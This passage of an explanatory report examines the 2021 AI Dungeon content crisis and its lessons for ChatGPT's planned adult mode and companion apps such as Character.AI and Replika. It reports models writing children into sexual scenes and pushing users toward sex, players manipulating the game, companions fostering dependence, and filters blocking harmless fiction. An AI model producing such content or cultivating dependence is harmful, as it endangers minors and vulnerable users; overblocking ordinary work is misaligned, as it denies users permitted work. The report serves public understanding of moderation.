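FoloToy could switch to another company's chatbot, and AI Dungeon's players could switch to NovelAI. Someone determined to produce prohibited stories in 2021 did not need OpenAI, because anyone could download GPT-2, and AI Dungeon had already written children into sexual scenes when it ran on that model.

Still, people who left for an open model generally had to accept weaker writing, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as the GPT-J model that NovelAI adopted. Someone also had to build and pay for the alternative service. A person who would misuse a popular app on impulse might not bother to switch. NovelAI's user numbers don't measure how many such people switched, because many users joined over privacy and false positives rather than to write prohibited stories.

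Restricting access to the strongest models does more to prevent misuse that requires them, such as writing sophisticated malware, than to prevent prohibited fiction. Latitude found that a model about a tenth the size of GPT-3 was good enough for its game, and it would probably be good enough for prohibited fiction too.

A model provider's control over an app can also change what the app's developer considers its job. Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving children after it moved to other suppliers and OpenAI could no longer shut down the game. OpenAI deserves only part of the credit, because Latitude had banned players for such content before. But in February 2021 Walton did not intend to police players' stories, whereas Latitude now filters what the model writes even in stories that nobody else will see.

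## What lessons did commentators draw for chatbots and companion apps?

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as "Players Manipulated GPT-3-Powered Game to Generate Sexually Explicit Material Involving Children". The title leaves out both Latitude and OpenAI. Some players did manipulate the game this way, but WIRED, whose article is the only report filed under the entry, also reported that the game itself sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

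Before April 2021, AI Dungeon had few safeguards for players to get around, so the word "manipulated" is also misleading. OpenAI had exempted the game from its filters, and any player could switch off Latitude's safe mode. The two companies had made prohibited material easy to get, though that doesn't excuse the people who asked for it.

### Did Latitude put all the blame on players?

Melhart and colleagues take nearly the opposite view from the one in the database, arguing that Latitude's response "pushed all the responsibility of the content to the users" even though the company's own system had co-written the stories.

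AI Dungeon's bans support the lessons commentators drew. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's article complained that the game automatically banned players for sending the model's own text back to it, which happens on every turn unless the player deletes the passage first. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits Latitude's later admission about wrongful bans.

"All the responsibility" is still too strong. Latitude lost subscribers, its app-store rating fell sharply, and OpenAI expected Latitude, not the players, to fix the game. It would be fairer to say that only players faced punishment over individual passages.

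Melhart and colleagues recommend that developers of such games establish who is responsible for the model's output and give players tools to deal with unwanted content. AI Dungeon already had some of these tools, which let players delete a passage or ask for another. They worked well enough for someone who didn't want a sex scene, but they didn't help a player whom the software had already banned. Melhart and colleagues also ask how anyone could audit the game when Latitude had not built the underlying model. Latitude ran into this problem with the unsafe data in OpenAI's base model.

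### Did the trouble begin with GPT-3?

Walton was already responding to complaints about sexual content in December 2019, when AI Dungeon ran on GPT-2. The Trust and Safety Foundation's case study, which Techdirt carried in 2021, is therefore wrong to say that "content problems began to develop" only once OpenAI gave the game access to GPT-3.

The mistake could mislead other developers because it makes the problem look like a side effect of a more powerful model. A developer who chose a small model for safety would not have got the safety they expected. Some of what looked like a new problem in 2021 had existed earlier, but OpenAI had only just started to measure it.

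The case study is more useful for the questions it raises for companies. One is how to apply moderation rules to content that "remains private and solely in the possession of the user". No AI Dungeon story fits that description, because other companies always handled the text, though the question is a good one for a diary on someone's own computer. The harder question for a chatbot company is what it may do with private text that it has to process. Latitude later answered that question with the Walls Approach.

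Game researchers have drawn a different lesson, that filters can block harmless content. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* cites AI Dungeon as a game whose filters restricted common fantasy elements. In the paper's own user tests, OpenAI's filters significantly affected some players, particularly in combat. The comparison fits OpenAI's standard filters better than Latitude's own filter of April 2021, which drew complaints mostly for flagging innocent mentions of children or ages.

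### What did Steven Adler conclude?

Steven Adler, OpenAI's former head of product safety, returned to the episode in October 2025, after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start offering erotica. He wrote an essay for the New York Times and then spoke to WIRED. GMX quotes him as recalling that much of the GPT-3 traffic his team examined was "devolving into all sorts of sexual fantasies". He warned that bringing erotica back might be premature while ChatGPT still had other safety problems.

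After the 2021 crisis, OpenAI barred erotic uses of its models. Fight the New Drug, a group that campaigns against pornography, reports that Adler's essay attributes the ban partly to stories about children and partly to the risk that people would become emotionally dependent on the AI.

The companies barely mentioned this second reason at the time. Altman's statement was about children, while Latitude's posts and the players' complaints were mostly about filters and privacy. OpenAI's staff may well have discussed dependence internally, and Adler was in a position to know. But he was writing four years later, when emotional dependence was a much more prominent concern. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

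The ban was also a smaller change than it sounds, because most of OpenAI's customers already had to filter out sexual content.

Adler's essay says that more than 30% of players' conversations were sexual. The figure probably comes from the security researcher's word count, which gave 31.4%, rather than from OpenAI's own measurement. If so, it has the same limits as the word count.

### What happened to ChatGPT's adult mode?

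Altman announced on X on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reported. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He also argued that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

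AI Dungeon's players had made much the same argument in 2021, and Latitude had largely accepted it. Altman had a commercial reason to accept it too. He suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

Many early objections were about children using ChatGPT. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban wrote that he did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough" (Fortune, 2025) and predicted that parents would keep their children away from the product. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (California Assembly Democratic Caucus, 2025), a press release from a California legislator, objected to the friendlier personality that Altman had promised along with the erotica. The release argued that a chatbot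 that acts like a friend is dangerous for vulnerable young people because they form emotional bonds with it.

Some people inside OpenAI also objected. Futurism reported that Beiermeister, then vice president of the product policy team, had told colleagues that the company's safeguards against child exploitation content were not strong enough. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its advisory board on wellbeing, and the members unanimously opposed the plan. They expected erotica to encourage unhealthy dependence and minors to find a way in. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

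According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes that involved children or a lack of consent. Latitude had faced almost the same problem in 2021, with far less money and much weaker models. Better models help to recognise a child character whose age the story never states, but they also write more convincing scenes in which consent or age is deliberately unclear.

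The other problem was new: ChatGPT had to estimate the ages of its users, while AI Dungeon's filter only had to work out the ages of characters. OpenAI's system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million treated as adults. If only one in twenty of them had asked for erotica, that would be 600,000 teenagers a week.

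OpenAI could reduce this error by giving people the under-18 version whenever it was unsure of their age, which Fortune (2025) later reported it planned to do. More adults would then have to prove their age, a trade-off like the one Latitude faced in deciding how strict to make its filter. Adults who used an identity document would also risk their privacy, because the company may be able to connect their real names to their sexual writing. AI Dungeon's two leaks in 2021 show that such writing can get out.

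OpenAI narrowed its plan for adult mode to text. A spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It said that it wanted to focus on other products first and that internal concerns and technical challenges had also contributed to the delay, but it insisted that adult mode was still coming. Six months later, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica remained in place.

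### Do users of companion apps have the same complaints?

Companion apps are chatbots designed for an ongoing personal relationship, often an emotional or romantic one. Their users complain of unwanted sexual content from the chatbot and of filters that block sexual content they do want. AI Dungeon's players would recognise both complaints, but studies of companion app users covered other products, so their findings are not lessons from AI Dungeon.

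In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues studied Character.AI, where users write descriptions of characters that other people can chat with. They analysed 2,468 descriptions, 1,468 from the most popular characters and 1,000 from a random sample. Among the popular characters, about 63% were in an intimate relationship with the user, and 22% had descriptions that involved violence or abuse. The descriptions show what creators wanted, but the researchers did not see what the chatbots wrote.

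They also read 2,078 Reddit posts about the conversations. A small group of users complained that characters pushed conversations towards sex, sometimes in role-play about parents and children, but complaints that the chatbots were not sexual enough were far more common. Users said the filter could cut off a reply halfway through, and that the characters had become duller as the company tightened it. The posts don't show what most of Character.AI's 20 million users want, because people who are happy with a filter have little reason to post about it and users under 18 have good reason to hide their age.

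Blame was as hard to assign as it had been in AI Dungeon, with one more party involved. When a character behaved badly, some users blamed Character.AI, some blamed the person who had written the character's description, and others blamed whoever was chatting with it and asked what that person had done to cause the behaviour. Character.AI's basic keyword filter also missed things. The researchers found and reported a character whose description identified it as a paedophile, but the company had not removed it several months later.

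Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, looked at how such complaints had changed. They narrowed 1.38 million posts to 3,292, written between 2017 and August 2025, in which people described their own romantic or sexual use of an AI companion. Almost 94% came from five Reddit communities about Replika and Character.AI. The researchers then sorted the posts by main topic.

| Main topic | Share of posts | Change in odds per year |
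|---|---|---|
| Technical issues | 31.0% | up 19% |
| Platform rules and moderation | 25.7% | up 36% |
| Risky or undesired chatbot behaviour | 20.2% | down 41% |
| Users' own behaviour and its consequences | 17.0% | up 20% |
| Affection for the companion | 6.1% | down 30% |

In the table, the share of posts about undesired behaviour fell as rules tightened, but this doesn't show that moderation worked. Each post counted towards only one topic, so more posts about filters would lower the other shares even if chatbots behaved just as badly as before. The category for undesired behaviour also includes forgetting the user's name and talking nonsense, so far fewer than 20.2% of the posts were about unwanted sex.

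Unwanted sexual content has also persisted. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do (2026)*, a study of people's experiences with AI companions, said that her companion "turns every topic into something sexual", but another had chosen the app Kindroid because it could create explicit images.

A setting that each user can change would help both of these people. AI Dungeon's safe mode was an early attempt at one. But such a setting cannot protect children who can change it, and in late October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from the platform. The ban removes one reason for filtering adults' conversations so strictly, but it requires Character.AI to identify its younger users, which OpenAI was finding difficult.

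### Where does the comparison break down?

AI Dungeon's players were angry about losing a story or having a stranger read it, while users of a companion app can feel that they have lost a partner. The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Fabes (2026) recounts in *Me and My Bot* that users described grief and betrayal, and that moderators of Replika's Reddit community posted suicide prevention resources. The company began to restore the feature within weeks.

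A company can't treat a new filter on a companion app as an ordinary software update. Chang and colleagues found that users often interpreted such a filter as rejection by their companion, and recommend that companies explain changes to intimate features clearly and in advance. Latitude's unannounced filter angered players too, but they didn't see it as rejection by the dungeon master.

Sex may also be a fairly small part of these relationships. Fabes used three language models to classify 5,504 Reddit posts from companion communities. Of the 970 that were mainly about the user's relationship with their own chatbot, companionship and romance each accounted for about 46%, and sexual content for only 8%. These percentages are rough, because all three models assigned the same topic to a post only about half the time. People may also be less willing to post about sex than about affection. Still,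 the gap is large, and it supports distinguishing AI erotica from AI romantic relationships. 404 Media reported that after Altman's announcement, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, regretted that people often confuse the two. AI Dungeon mainly raised questions about erotica, but a companion app could ban all sexual content and still leave its users dependent on it.

Some users already describe themselves as addicted. Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 posts on the subject, including screenshots showing as many as 19 hours of Character.AI use in a day. One person who averaged almost seven hours a day had hoped to feel less lonely but felt lonelier. Others said the chatbots had helped them get away from more harmful addictions. Because the researchers chose posts about addiction, the sample shows what heavy use can be like but not how often it happens.

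The children in the 2021 dispute were mostly fictional, and the ages of AI Dungeon's players received little public discussion. Children often use companion apps themselves. Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of American teenagers had interacted with an AI companion in the spring of 2025, and a fifth of the popular Character.AI descriptions they studied were set in schools.

A filter like Latitude's does little about dependence because it checks each reply for prohibited content. A companion that told a lonely teenager every night how much it missed them would pass. Rules for this kind of harm have to cover how the chatbot presents itself and how long people use it. OpenAI introduced some rules of this kind in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched in August 2026 as the default for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not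 for you* that this version is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user, and that parents can block access at set times.

ChatGPT for Teens also faces a version of AI Dungeon's privacy problem. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about a few serious risks, such as self-harm, but they cannot read the conversations. This is more careful than Latitude's human review in 2021, but it depends on the software noticing the danger. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the teen version in October 2026 and found that its safeguards were not working as promised.
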